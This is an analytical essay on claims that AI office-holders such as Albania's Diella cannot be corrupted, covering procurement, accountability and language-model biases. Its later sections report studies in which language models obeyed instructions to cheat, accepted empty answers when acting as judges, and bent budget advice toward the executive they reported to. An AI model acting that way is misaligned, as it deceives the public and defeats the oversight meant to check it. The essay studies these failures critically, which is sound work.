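# The claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted, and who answers for what they do

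## AI systems put forward as officials, and the terms of the dispute

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a new cabinet that included an AI system. The system is called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun, and Rama put it in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods, works and services by public bodies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), and described Diella as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

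The term *AI office-holder* means any AI system that its promoters publicly present as holding or seeking a post such as minister, mayor or member of parliament, whatever its legal standing. Such a system may have little legal standing. The Albanian president's decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella. When a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor in 2024 on behalf of a chatbot, the local authorities explained in Laramie County's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that only the man was a candidate.

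The incorruptibility claim is that a machine in office will be more honest than a person because it has no interests of its own, no relatives to favour, no prejudice and no fatigue. Critics make three replies. First, people still choose the system's rules, data and uses, so a dishonest official can work through those choices. Second, officials can escape blame for their own decisions by attributing them to the system, which makes it an accountability shield. Third, each such appointment accustoms the public to machines in office, until an arrangement that once seemed absurd seems ordinary. A user on Albanian Facebook raised the concern about blame on the day of the announcement. Tirana Times quoted the user as expecting the stealing to continue, "but now the blame will go to Diella."

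Rama's promise combines the claim that nobody can bribe the machine with the claim that the tenders will be free of corruption. Even if the first is true, the second needs further argument, because many people handle a tender and some of them could be corrupt at steps the machine doesn't control.

### Four earlier candidates

In 2017, Victoria University of Wellington, the technology company Touchtech and the entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen launched SAM in New Zealand, a chatbot billed as the world's first virtual politician. Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017) included a first-person statement under SAM's name that offered decisions "without bias" and a politician that would "never knowingly tell a lie". Touchtech used the words "truly neutral", and the title of the launch release, Scoop's *Meet SAM*, included "the Politician Who Never Lies?"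 SAM's makers therefore promised impartiality and honesty, but by honesty they meant telling the truth, which had little to do with bribes. Their closest claim to tirelessness was that SAM had an "infinite" memory.

Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018. He asked voters to let AI "determine policies by gathering city data", in the translation by SoraNews24 (2018), and grape Japan summed up his promise as fair and balanced politics, which is a claim of impartiality. CNN Türk also reports him saying there would be no room for bribery, favouritism or sentiment. That would add honesty in Rama's sense, but the exact words deserve some caution because this is a Turkish rendering of a Japanese statement. None of these versions mentions tirelessness.

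Supporters of Alisa, a voice assistant from the Russian technology company Yandex, put it forward for the presidential election of March 2018. Their website advertised a candidate that would be available around the clock and that "depends on logic", is "not led by emotions" and "doesn't seek personal advantages", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Artificial Intelligence Robot 'Alisa' Nominated for Russian President* (2017). According to VRROOM's *Russia’s Next Head Of State Could Be A Virtual Entity*, the website also said that the robot "acts honestly" and is immune to ageing and fatigue. Of the four campaigns, only this one plainly promised honesty, impartiality and tirelessness together.

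Victor Miller, who worked at the local library in Cheyenne, built the chatbot VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) on OpenAI's GPT-4 and proposed to serve as its "meat avatar", the human body that would carry out its decisions. Wolfson (2024) reported in *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* that the campaign aimed to rise above the corruption and personal agendas Miller saw in politics, and that the chatbot claimed to work without prior bias or prejudice. In Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city*, Miller went further and promised that VIC would make no mistakes. He also promised speed, rather than the stamina Alisa's supporters had emphasized, saying VIC would get through the hundreds of pages of meeting papers that he doubted any human official read. After Miller lost, KGAB, a Cheyenne radio station, reported that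 he planned for his nephew to run for the city council in 2026 and hand the seat to VIC.

### A language model with a face

VIC and Diella both run on large language models. Such a model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The likelihoods come from training, in which developers run the program over an enormous body of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to produce answers that people find useful. Whoever deploys the model can place instructions, and often documents, ahead of each question.

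The avatar is separate from the software that produces the answers. One program turns the user's speech into text, another reads the answer aloud, and a third moves the lips of an animated figure, which in Diella's case is a woman in traditional Albanian dress. A different figure could deliver the same answers. It matters more for a public office that someone can replace all the underlying software while keeping the same name and face. OpenAI cut off VIC in June 2024 because its terms did not allow political campaigning, and Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America’s AI mayoral candidate*, described how Miller quickly assembled a "VIC 2.0" on the same service. He had Meta's Llama 3, a model from another company, in mind as a fallback, and voters would still have seen VIC if he had switched to it.

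A system's configuration is the set of human choices that fix how it behaves: its instructions, criteria, weights, underlying model and access rights. Miller instructed VIC to have a sense of humour, to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes. Those are political choices, the last a fairly drastic one, and he made them before anyone had asked the system about Cheyenne.

An AI official can also inherit political leanings from its underlying model. When Thier asked about VIC's politics, Miller shrugged and said that it was a mainstream OpenAI model, which by most accounts leaned a little left. Such a leaning is hard to reconcile with a promise to get past human bias. Alisa was a worse case. The Moscow Times noted that the campaign kept silent about answers a Facebook user had drawn from the assistant, including approval of Soviet secret prisons and of shooting "enemies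 of the people". Nobody had bribed Alisa to give these answers, so showing that a machine takes no money does not show that it is impartial. A system with no private interests can still favour one side.

### Four things sold under the same words

"AI mayor" and "AI minister" can mean at least four different products. The most limited is a chatbot with a face, which answers questions or delivers messages but makes no decisions. Patrick (2025) reported in *Could Japan soon be governed by chatbots?* that the Japanese city of Yokosuka has an avatar of its mayor, Katsuaki Uechi, that gives translated speeches in English on the city's website.

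An AI adviser produces drafts or recommendations that a person may use, change or throw away. The mayor of Sagamihara, Kentaro Motomura, answers his city council from AI drafts, and he says the software learned from three years of earlier council answers. He delivers the answers himself, and the council can hold him responsible for what he says.

A scoring or flagging tool processes cases in bulk and attaches a number or a warning to each, for example that a bid lacks a certificate or looks suspiciously like a rival's. A person then acts on the result. The tool can have more influence than the adviser, even though it makes no arguments, because an official with several hundred files will open the flagged ones and may never look at the rest.

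Another kind of system produces the decision itself, as in Matsuda's plan for Japan. In Patrick's description, citizens would register their views online, AI would turn those views into policy, and the whole political class could be removed. People would keep only the power to inspect the algorithms and revise them when errors or biases were found.

Fumiko Kudo, a Japanese public policy consultant, drew the main distinction in this dispute some years before Diella. In *AI in Politics*, Kudo (2019) accepts AI that gathers evidence, lays out options or helps representatives deliberate. She rejects AI that replaces their discussion and decision, because she thinks Japan's constitution can be read as requiring representatives to argue with one another as well as to register what the public wants.

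Promoters cross that line easily, often within days. In June 2024 Miller told Wolfson that he would "let this machine do 100% of the voting". Less than two weeks later the campaign published a column in *Innovation and Integrity*, signed by both Miller and the chatbot (Miller, 2024), which assured voters that final decisions would "always rest with elected officials". Descriptions of Diella's role changed in the same way. At the launch it was to "manage and award" all public tenders, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2025), and Dawn (2025) reported that it would take all decisions on them. A week later, in an address to parliament covered by Fortune (2025), the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them". CADE's *Albania names first AI-generated minister to fight corruption* describes a gradual transfer of the power to award contracts from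 the ministries to the AI. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, describes an assistant that drafts documents and checks paperwork while a human procurement expert reviews its recommendations at each stage. On the government's e-Albania portal, DW found a smiling avatar that greeted users with simple answers.

These descriptions and plans don't show what Diella actually did, and they cannot all support the same promise. Someone can bribe a human expert who has the power to overrule the system. If nobody has that power, the case for incorruptibility is stronger, but it is harder to say who answers for a bad award.

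To tell whether an AI system is an adviser or a decision-maker, it is more useful to look at what happens when the responsible official disagrees with its output than at the product's label. An official who approves whatever the system proposes has made it the decision-maker, even though its code is unchanged. Miller proposed to do this. Under Wyoming law, he would have been the mayor and the votes would have been his. Only his word bound him to follow the chatbot, as he acknowledged to Wolfson: "You would need to believe in my campaign promise." Even if the chatbot could not be corrupted, the voters of Cheyenne would still have depended on Miller's honesty.

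### Corruption, discretion and accountability

Corruption is the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. It includes bribery, favouritism towards relatives or allies, and the rigging of contracts. An official who picks a bad supplier through incompetence is not corrupt, because the official did not act for private gain. Likewise, a program that systematically marks down small firms is unfair but not corrupt. Much of the appeal of the claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted is that a program has no bank account or relatives, so it cannot itself gain from awarding a contract. The people with power over the program can gain, and the definition covers them as it covers any official.

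Discretion is the freedom an official has to choose between outcomes within the rules. A clerk who must issue a certificate to anyone with the right papers has almost none. Kudo finds relatively little discretion where officials carry out settled policy, more where they draft policy, and most where they must weigh goods that share no common measure, as when dividing 50 trillion yen between medical care for the elderly, support for unemployed young people, and science. People can bribe officials to use their discretion in a particular way, but discretion also has honest uses. Patrick Collins, the mayor whom Miller hoped to unseat, told Wolfson about a downtown parking garage that people thought was unsafe at night. The data did not support their view, but the city was installing emergency call boxes anyway because Collins wanted people to feel safe enough to use it. A system that worked only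 from crime figures would presumably have saved the money, but it is far from obvious that it would have governed better.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, court, audit office or electorate, can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal or a lost election. The word is often used more loosely, as praise for something like openness or good conduct.

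An arrangement that lacks any of these parts is not accountability. A minister who publishes every document, but whom nobody can question or remove, is transparent but unaccountable. The audit trail that McCarthy Tétrault lists among Diella's planned features would not make the system accountable by itself either. A record of how each recommendation came about would help a forum understand an award, perhaps much better than committee members' memories would. But someone must still have the standing to ask about the record and the power to act on the answer, and someone must face the consequences. With an AI minister, it is unclear who that is. Diella has no salary, seat or liberty to lose, but the prime minister, the agency that built and runs the system (AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society) and the ministry that signs the contract are all possible actors in Bovens's sense.

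### How a public tender runs, and why it attracts bribes

The contracting authority is the public body that runs a tender and signs the contract. It first decides that it needs something, such as a hospital wing, and sets money aside. Its staff write the terms of reference, which describe what the supplier must deliver. They also decide who may bid, the highest price the authority will pay and how to compare offers. The authority then publishes a notice with a deadline, and firms send in bids whose contents should stay secret until then.

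A committee opens the bids, rejects the incomplete and ineligible ones, and ranks the rest, sometimes by price alone but often by both price and quality. The authority announces a winner. Losing firms usually have a short period to challenge the result with a review body or in court. The longest part begins after the contract is signed. The supplier does the work, inspectors accept or refuse it, and the authority pays, often after the two sides have amended the quantities or the price.

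Money explains most of the temptation. Suppose a road contract is worth €10 million and the winner can expect a profit of €500,000. A firm that would otherwise lose can bribe the deciding official with €200,000 and still make €300,000, or more if it recovers some of the bribe by charging a higher price or laying thinner asphalt. For an official who earns €20,000 a year, the bribe is ten years' salary. Taxpayers bear the cost, but each loses too little to notice. Rival bidders have a reason to complain, but where quality counts, they must show that a score that looks like a judgment was a favour. Firms can also rig a tender without an official's help by agreeing among themselves who will win and at what price.

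Albania's public contracts for roads, hospitals and energy projects are worth billions of euros and have prompted allegations of kickbacks and favouritism, Tirana Times reported at the time of the appointment. The European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as a major obstacle to Albania joining the European Union, which Rama's government hopes to do by 2030.

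## The case for an official that cannot be bribed

Rama has argued for Diella mainly by describing Albanian society. Soon after the appointment, Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quoted him as saying that Diella "never sleeps", needs no pay and has no personal interests, and that "she has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania". In a January 2026 interview with the New York Times, as quoted by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and that fully fair and transparent dealings are not easy in "a country of cousins".

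Albania has about 2.3 million people, so a member of a tender committee may well know one of the bidders, or know someone who does. Favours begin at informal meetings over coffee, often without any money changing hands. An official with no interest in a bribe may still give way for fear of reprisals, because the bidder has friends who can end the official's career.

Diella's own speech made a similar case. On 18 September 2025 Rama gave the avatar part of his speaking time in parliament for a three-minute speech. According to the text released by the Albanian Government, it could address the chamber only during his time. Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, quoted the line "I have no personal ambition or interests either", along with an assurance that Diella embodied duty, accountability and transparency as strictly as any human colleague. According to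 Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, the speech also described the inhumane decisions of people in power, never machines, as the real danger to constitutions. Probably the best thing in the speech is this comparative argument that a machine should be judged against what human officials have actually done.

The same speech included a complaint that the word "unconstitutional" had hurt Diella. This is hard to reconcile with the speech's denial of self-interest, since anyone who can be hurt has something to lose and is easier to pressure. But neither statement is evidence about the system. Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025) noted that the origin of the speech was unclear, and a language model will readily deny self-interest if instructed to.

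### The argument grows more modest

Rama gave a much fuller version at the RuhrSummit, a technology and business conference in Bochum, Germany, where he was guest of honour on 1 July 2026, according to the Albanian Embassy. In the Albanian Government's English text, he describes corruption as "an architectural failure" as well as a moral one. He says it flourishes wherever unnecessary discretion survives and citizens must ask another person for something already theirs by right. Albania has put more than 1,000 services online, close to 95 percent of the total by his count. He says citizens no longer meet the clerk who used to hold the stamp, and that it is "extraordinarily difficult to bribe a server".

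Jakes offers some outside support for this in *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, crediting the online services with ending an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. The same approach is harder to apply to tenders. A server that issues a birth certificate only has to check that the applicant qualifies for one, but whoever compares two hospital designs still has to judge their quality, even without meeting the bidders face to face.

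In Bochum, Rama proposed a smaller role for AI than he had promised in 2025. He said humans would keep judgment, accountability and responsibility, while AI would give honest officials better information and make dishonest decisions "dramatically harder to hide". He conceded that an algorithm has no conscience, but said it "has no cousin" and that nobody can invite it to dinner or phone it discreetly. He said the aim was to reduce "the power to decide in the dark".

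He conceded more at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, in a speech largely about political manipulation. Rama (2026) argued in *Fjalimi i plotë nga kryeministri Edi Rama në OKB*, the full text of the speech, that machines have no ambitions of their own but serve those of others, so the greatest danger was that AI would obey the wrong person perfectly. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports his view that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public effect needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it. 24 Ore's *Rama në Asamblenë e OKB-së* adds his demand that public bodies using AI keep a clear chain of legal and human accountability.

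This argument is better than the promise of tenders "100 percent free" of corruption, but it weakens the case based on the machine's lack of ambition. A system with no ambitions has no motive to sell a contract. It also has no motive to refuse when someone with access to it tells it to favour a friend, whereas a decent human official would sometimes refuse.

### Klitgaard's formula and the bargain behind a bribe

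Rama's account of discretion resembles the best-known formula in research on corruption. Robert Klitgaard, an American scholar of public policy, put it forward in his book *Controlling Corruption* (1988) and restated it in a magazine of the IMF (1998):

C = M + D − A

Corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Monopoly means only one office can grant what a person or firm needs. If drivers could get a licence at any of five counters, they would avoid a clerk who asked for a bribe. Discretion gives the official a decision to sell, and accountability makes selling it risky. Road tenders tend to score badly on all three, because there is one buyer, a committee that judges quality, and perhaps a review body that rarely overturns decisions.

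*Corruption and institutional design* (2017) sets out the advice that follows from the formula, which is to reduce monopoly and discretion and to strengthen accountability. The formula can't be used for actual calculation, because discretion and accountability have no common unit. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard’s Misleading “Corruption Formula”* criticises it, while honouring Klitgaard as a giant of the field. The formula does help to separate the effects of an automated evaluator. Discretion falls if software scores the bids by published criteria. Accountability rises if the software keeps records and somebody uses them. Monopoly, which Rama says least about, could get worse, because a single national system would replace the separate judgments of many committees.

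The formula describes the conditions for bribery. The bribe itself is a bargain between a payer and an official who wants something, and a little algebra shows when the two can agree. Let V be the firm's profit from winning, and q the amount by which the official can raise its chance of winning. The firm will then pay up to qV. The official faces a probability p of getting caught and punished, which would cost F in lost salary, reputation and liberty, and also wants some compensation c for effort and a bad conscience. They can strike a deal only if

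qV > pF + c

Take again the road contract with a profit of €500,000, and suppose the official can raise the firm's chance of winning from 10 to 90 percent. That help is worth €400,000 to the firm. If punishment would cost the official €1 million and the chance of it is 5 percent, the risk comes to €50,000, which leaves a lot of money for the two of them to divide. (These figures are invented, but the gap between them is the point.)

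An automated evaluator would change this bargain in the following steps:

1. The contracting authority publishes its criteria and their weights before it knows who will bid.
2. Firms submit sealed electronic bids, so that no official can pass a rival's price to a friend.
3. The software takes the price, delivery date, certificates and other facts from each bid, applies the same criteria to all of them and ranks the results.
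4. The system stores the bids, its settings and every score.
5. The authority awards the contract to the top bidder, or an official overrules the ranking and signs a written reason.

Part of this was still a plan in January 2026, when Jakes reported that Diella would soon summarize bids and assess which bidder was best qualified.

At the third step, the software has no use for the money and the official can no longer promise the result. That promise matters because a firm cannot sue over a bribe that failed to work. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.05, the official's help is worth €25,000, which is less than the €50,000 risk, so there is no deal. If the stored records raise the chance of punishment to 50 percent, the official's risk rises to €500,000, and no deal is possible even if q is still 0.8.

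So the case for the machine does not require a perfect evaluator. Officials can keep the power to overrule it, as Rama proposed in Bochum, provided that they run a serious risk when they use that power dishonestly. However, keeping a log does not change p if nobody reads it.

### Four claims in one

The claim that AI officials cannot be corrupted combines four statements: that the machine wants nothing, has no kin, does not tire, and treats like cases alike. Each needs different evidence, and some are better supported than others.

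Software has no private wants for a bribe to satisfy, but the offer of a bribe might still affect its decisions. A language model processes whatever text a bid contains, and it was trained on human writing, in which offers, threats and flattery often succeed. Testers could submit pairs of bids that are identical except that one includes an offer, a threat or flattery, and see whether the scores differ. Finding no difference over many pairs would be much stronger evidence than the avatar's assurance that it has no interests.

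The absence of kin may be the strongest of the four in a country like Albania, because a favour to a cousin often leaves no payment for an investigator to trace. Software has no cousins, classmates or party card. Nobody can threaten its career, although they can threaten the people who run it. But a model can still favour some bidders. It might score a famous company more highly because its training text contained more praise of that company. Testers can check for this by swapping the names on otherwise unchanged bids. To show that the system reduces favouritism in real contracts, they would also have to compare how often firms with ties to officials win before and after it comes into use. Rama did not help his case when, according to Ta Nea, he joked that Diella is his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

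Fatigue can make dishonesty easier to hide. A committee with forty bids of several hundred pages each will skim, and a favoured firm can hope that nobody notices a missing guarantee. Software applies the same computing effort to the fortieth bid as to the first, but language models have trouble with long inputs. *Context Rot* (2025) reported that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma, the company that published it, has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells search software that helps developers give models shorter inputs. An agency could check for the problem itself by planting the same defect on page 10 of one bid and page 500 of another.

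### Does a language model treat like cases alike?

A conventional program that adds up points by fixed rules always gives the same bid the same score, but a language model may not, because the software that runs it usually picks each next word partly at random. Its answers may vary even when operators switch off this randomness. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and received 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes how the computer rounds its sums. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. An agency can therefore demand exact repeatability from its supplier and run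 its own tests to check it.

Real bids always differ, however, and it is harder to ensure that irrelevant differences don't change the result. Some of the clearest measurements of this problem come from job applications, where a model also compares documents from competitors. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, then swapped the names so that qualifications could not explain the choice. The models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of cases. The order of the CVs had a larger effect, with the models choosing the first one 63.5 percent of the time.

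With an order effect of that size, a clerk who controlled only the order of the documents in a tender could sell an advantage. Between two equally good bids, moving a firm to the top of the file would raise its chance of winning by 13.5 percentage points. If the contract's profit is €500,000, that increase is worth €67,500 to the firm, which is more than the €50,000 risk in the earlier example.

Other effects are smaller or stranger. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai had models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than other candidates with comparable qualifications, which the researchers estimated could change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Text with no content can also affect a model's judgment. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025),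 Zhao and colleagues asked models to decide whether an answer to a problem was correct, but replaced the answer with a lone colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". The models, including leading commercial ones, often accepted it as correct.

None of these experiments used public tenders, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the percentages may not hold for the system a government buys. The experiments do show that equal treatment can't be taken for granted. The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told AFP, in the report that Arab News carried, that language models "reflect society; they have biases", and that there was no reason to believe they solve the problem of corruption. His second point doesn't quite follow from his first, because a bias such as preferring the first document in the file becomes corruption only when somebody discovers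 it and sells the first place.

Some of these faults also have simple remedies. In Rozado's study, the preference for women became negligible when the models rated each CV separately. An agency could score bids one at a time, remove the bidders' names, and run any comparison in both orders. A human committee could hardly repeat a comparison afresh, because its members would remember the bids they had just read.

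### A flawed machine against a captured official

A captured official makes decisions that serve a private interest instead of the public. Even a rather poor evaluator may be an improvement on such an official. Suppose corrupt committees rig one tender in five, and rigging raises the price by 20 percent. The average loss over all tenders is 4 percent. Suppose a machine instead picks the wrong bid by mistake in one tender out of four, and each mistake costs 5 percent. Its average loss is 1.25 percent, so the public pays less even though the machine gets more tenders wrong than the committees rig.

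The example assumes that nobody deliberately exploits the system's mistakes. A committee's weaknesses are local, but every authority using the same system shares the same flaw, and bidders will look for it. Once a firm learns which phrases raise its score, it can use them in every tender without bribing anyone. Some mistakes are also more expensive than others, and missing a cartel can cost far more than 5 percent. Erjon Curraj, an expert in digital transformation, warned in the same AFP report that Diella might misread documents, wrongly flag a supplier or miss signs of collusion.

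An AI official is also easier to check for favouritism than a human one. If the agency has kept the bid, the instructions and the exact version of the model, an auditor can rerun the evaluation with only the bidder's name changed. If the score changes, the auditor has found favouritism. No investigator can do this with a member of a tender committee, who can always give a respectable reason for preferring a cousin's bid. The model's written explanation is weaker evidence than the rerun, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and it may not reflect what produced the score.

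But an audit needs outsiders with access to the system. Jakes reports that Diella's work is open to audit, but in September 2025 the Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi told AFP there was no information about how the system worked. If only the agency that runs the system can repeat an evaluation, the public has to rely on that agency's honesty, and Rama's argument was supposed to make that unnecessary.

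Jakes also writes that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has removed, because it is meant to prevent corruption, not detect it. This seems too pessimistic. Prevention should change the contracts in measurable ways, such as more bidders per tender, prices further below the authority's estimate, and fewer wins for firms with political connections. Other reforms could produce the same changes, so researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar authorities that adopted the system later. This test is demanding, but it is reasonable to ask a government that promises clean tenders to plan for it.

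### What critics would have to show

Critics need to show that the whole arrangement, including the people involved, does no better than what it replaced. Supporters can accept that AI systems are biased and that people configure them, and still reply that human committees are biased too and that bribing one official was easier than tampering with an audited system.

They could do this by showing that the bargain moves elsewhere. If a firm can pay the person who writes the specifications or sets the weights, the committee's q may fall to zero while someone else's rises. Dervishi's version of this objection is that a corrupt system could supply manipulated data, or use filters to hide information from Diella, and so "legitimize old corruption with new software". Supporters would still have an answer if the new bargain were riskier or involved fewer people. Critics would have to show that it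 costs the public as much as the old one.

They could also argue that the machine's errors lose more money than the corruption it prevents. This is most plausible where there was little corruption to begin with, or where quality is hard to score.

Klitgaard's formula also supports an argument against the machine. An evaluator that reduces officials' discretion may also reduce their accountability if they can blame it for decisions. Corruption could then rise even though officials decide less. According to Arab News, the Albanian opposition leader, Sali Berisha, asked in parliament, "Who will control Diella?" In his UN speech, Rama accepted that a person must answer for each decision. For his argument to work in a tender, bidders must be able to identify that person, who must not be the one who chose the settings in secret.

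## What people still decide when a machine picks the winner

Critics reply that even if nobody can bribe the machine that scores the bids, bidders can still make corrupt deals with the people who control other steps. The machine guarantees only that bids are scored as the rules, documents and instructions prescribe, and a dishonest official may have written those.

One way to test this objection is to follow a single tender from start to finish and ask, at each stage, who chooses, how they could help a friend, and whether an AI evaluator would notice. In this example, a health ministry wants a new hospital wing, and an official there wants a particular firm to build it.

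### Before any bid arrives

The ministry's leaders decide what it needs and how urgently. They can claim a need mainly because a friend sells the product that would meet it, or split one large purchase into several that each fall below the value at which the law requires open competition. Declaring an emergency may let them skip competition altogether. The World Bank's *Procurement Regulations* (2025) reserve that term for cases in which the Bank considers a country in urgent need of help because of a disaster or conflict, but a government that declares its own emergencies may be less constrained. An AI evaluator would not detect any of this, because it starts work when bids arrive, and a direct purchase gives it nothing to compare. Someone could commission a separate program to check all state purchases for strings of contracts just below the threshold.

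Staff or hired consultants then write the specification. The World Bank's rules provide for "early market engagement", meaning meetings or written exchanges with potential bidders and their trade bodies. Officials need this contact because few of them know what the market can supply. But after a firm explains its product to them, the product's exact dimensions may end up in the tender documents. An AI evaluator would then be following the rules correctly if it marked down every rival that missed those dimensions. A language model could help more by comparing a draft specification with the products on sale and warning when only one fits. Somebody would still have to judge the warning, because a narrow requirement can be legitimate, as when a new lift has to fit an old shaft.

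### Sixty percent or eighty

The ministry also sets out in the documents how it will combine price and quality. The World Bank's *Procurement Beginners Guide to IPF* (2023) calls the non-price part, such as quality, risk and sustainability, "rated criteria". Suppose two firms bid for the wing. Bid A costs €9 million and gets 70 points out of 100 for quality. Bid B costs €10 million and gets 90. The price score is the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, times 100, so A gets 100 and B gets 90. Each bid's total is the weighted average of its price and quality scores.

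| Weight on price | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 90 | B |
| 66.7% | 90 | 90 | tie |
| 80% | 94 | 90 | A |

If w is the weight on price, A's total is 100w + 70(1 − w), or 70 + 30w. B's total is 90 whatever the weight, so A wins only when w is above two-thirds.

A ministry short of money could defend giving price a weight of 80 percent, and one worried about the quality of its operating theatres could defend 60 percent. Sealed bids give less protection than one might expect, because an official who knows from earlier contracts that A is usually cheap and B usually good can choose the weight that suits B before seeing any prices.

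The ministry also chooses the price formula, which probably fewer people read. If the formula gives 100 points to the cheapest bid and zero to the most expensive, B's price score drops from 90 to 0, and A wins at any price weight above one-sixth.

A losing bid can change which firm wins. If price counts for 70 percent of the score, A beats B by 91 to 90. Then a third firm offers a poor building, worth 20 points for quality, at €7.5 million. Because this is now the lowest price, A's price score falls to 83.3 and B's to 75. B now wins with 79.5 points, against 79.3 for A and 76 for the third firm. A friend of B could submit that bid without ever expecting to build anything.

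An AI evaluator would do all these sums correctly and find nothing wrong with them. To detect the favour, someone would have to compare many tenders and check whether the ministry's weights change with the firms it expects to bid.

The official may not need to change the weights. Suppose the documents require every bidder to have completed three hospital buildings in the past five years, and firm A has completed only two. This rule sounds prudent, but it removes A before scoring starts, and the ministry pays €1 million more whatever the weights are. The result also looks better on paper, because B is now the lowest bidder. Its price score rises to 100 and, with 80 percent of the weight on price, its total rises from 90 to 98 without any change in its offer. Software that also checks eligibility would exclude A faster than a committee would, and there would be no irregularity to report, because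 A does fail the test.

In the terms of Klitgaard's formula, the discretion has moved from the committee to whoever writes the documents.

### What the evaluator knows about a firm

Most of the evaluator's information about a bidder comes from certificates and registers that people fill in. Orda.kz's *The Kerbulak Experience* describes a scheme that exploited Kazakhstan's points system for rating contractors. Participants invented construction projects, printed fake completion certificates, registered them on the public procurement portal and got personal contacts in the building inspectorate and local government to confirm the experience. They then used this false experience to qualify for tenders and win them. An unbribable points system would have ranked these firms just as highly, because officials had confirmed the false entries.

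Ownership can be just as hard to see from a bid. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, examined tenders at AMMC, a mining company in Uzbekistan. It found that a firm with one employee, no website and no office in the country had won at least 56 tenders worth $22.5 million, as relayed by Kun.uz (2026). Another firm won contracts worth $13 million while it reported to the British company register that it was not trading. Software with access to that register might have caught the second firm by checking its accounts against its contracts. It would have had more trouble identifying the owners, because the register at first listed British nominees, people who hold a company in their own names for someone else. Backdated changes appeared there only after the journalists began asking questions in December 2025.

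Past awards provide thousands of real bids and their winners as training data, but some of those winners were chosen as favours. Suppose that, in contests between equally good bids, firms with political connections beat firms without them 70 percent of the time. A model trained to predict winners will learn to use the connection, or something that tends to go with it. Hiding the firms' names won't prevent this, because an address in the capital or a long list of earlier state contracts can also indicate that a firm is connected.

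If the ministry then awards each contract to the bid with the higher predicted chance, the connected firm wins all of these contests instead of 70 percent. An ordinary accuracy test would favor the biased model because it matches 70 percent of past awards, while a fair model that ignored connections would match only 50 percent. The new awards also lengthen the connected firms' records and go into the next round of training data.

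Nobody has to intend this, although a dishonest official could choose the data because of it.

### Who writes the instructions

People are more willing to ask a program for dishonesty through training data or a general goal than through explicit rules. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report ten die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When people made the reports themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had to delegate the reports to a program. About 75 percent of them stayed honest when they gave it an explicit rule for each possible roll, about half when they chose one of three sets of training examples, and about 15 percent when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

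The participants were members of the American public playing for cents rather than officials with a road contract at stake, but the pattern fits tenders uncomfortably well. Few officials would write down a rule that B must win. An official can make much the same request by telling a system to learn from "successful" past awards or to value "proven partners", and can deny it far more easily.

A human scorer might refuse to cheat. In further experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people obeyed about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat outright, even though refusing cost them money, while language models obeyed about 60 to 95 percent. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's own instruction, but that helps little if the person writing the instruction wants the favour. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024. Current models may refuse more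 often, although the oldest of the four was the easiest to restrain.

Whoever checks the system also needs to see its full instructions. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a legal system, the judge's prompt begins with a slot named "corruption_secret" and then tells the judge to apply the current law mechanically, as a strict logical processor. Anyone who saw only the second part would think this judge could not be corrupted.

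Even an innocent-looking line in a model's instructions can change what it recommends. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on research, marketing or equipment. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The researchers instructed every model to be objective and varied two sentences about whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When income was on course to miss the target narrowly, models that reported to the chief executive deepened their recommended cuts to research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor.

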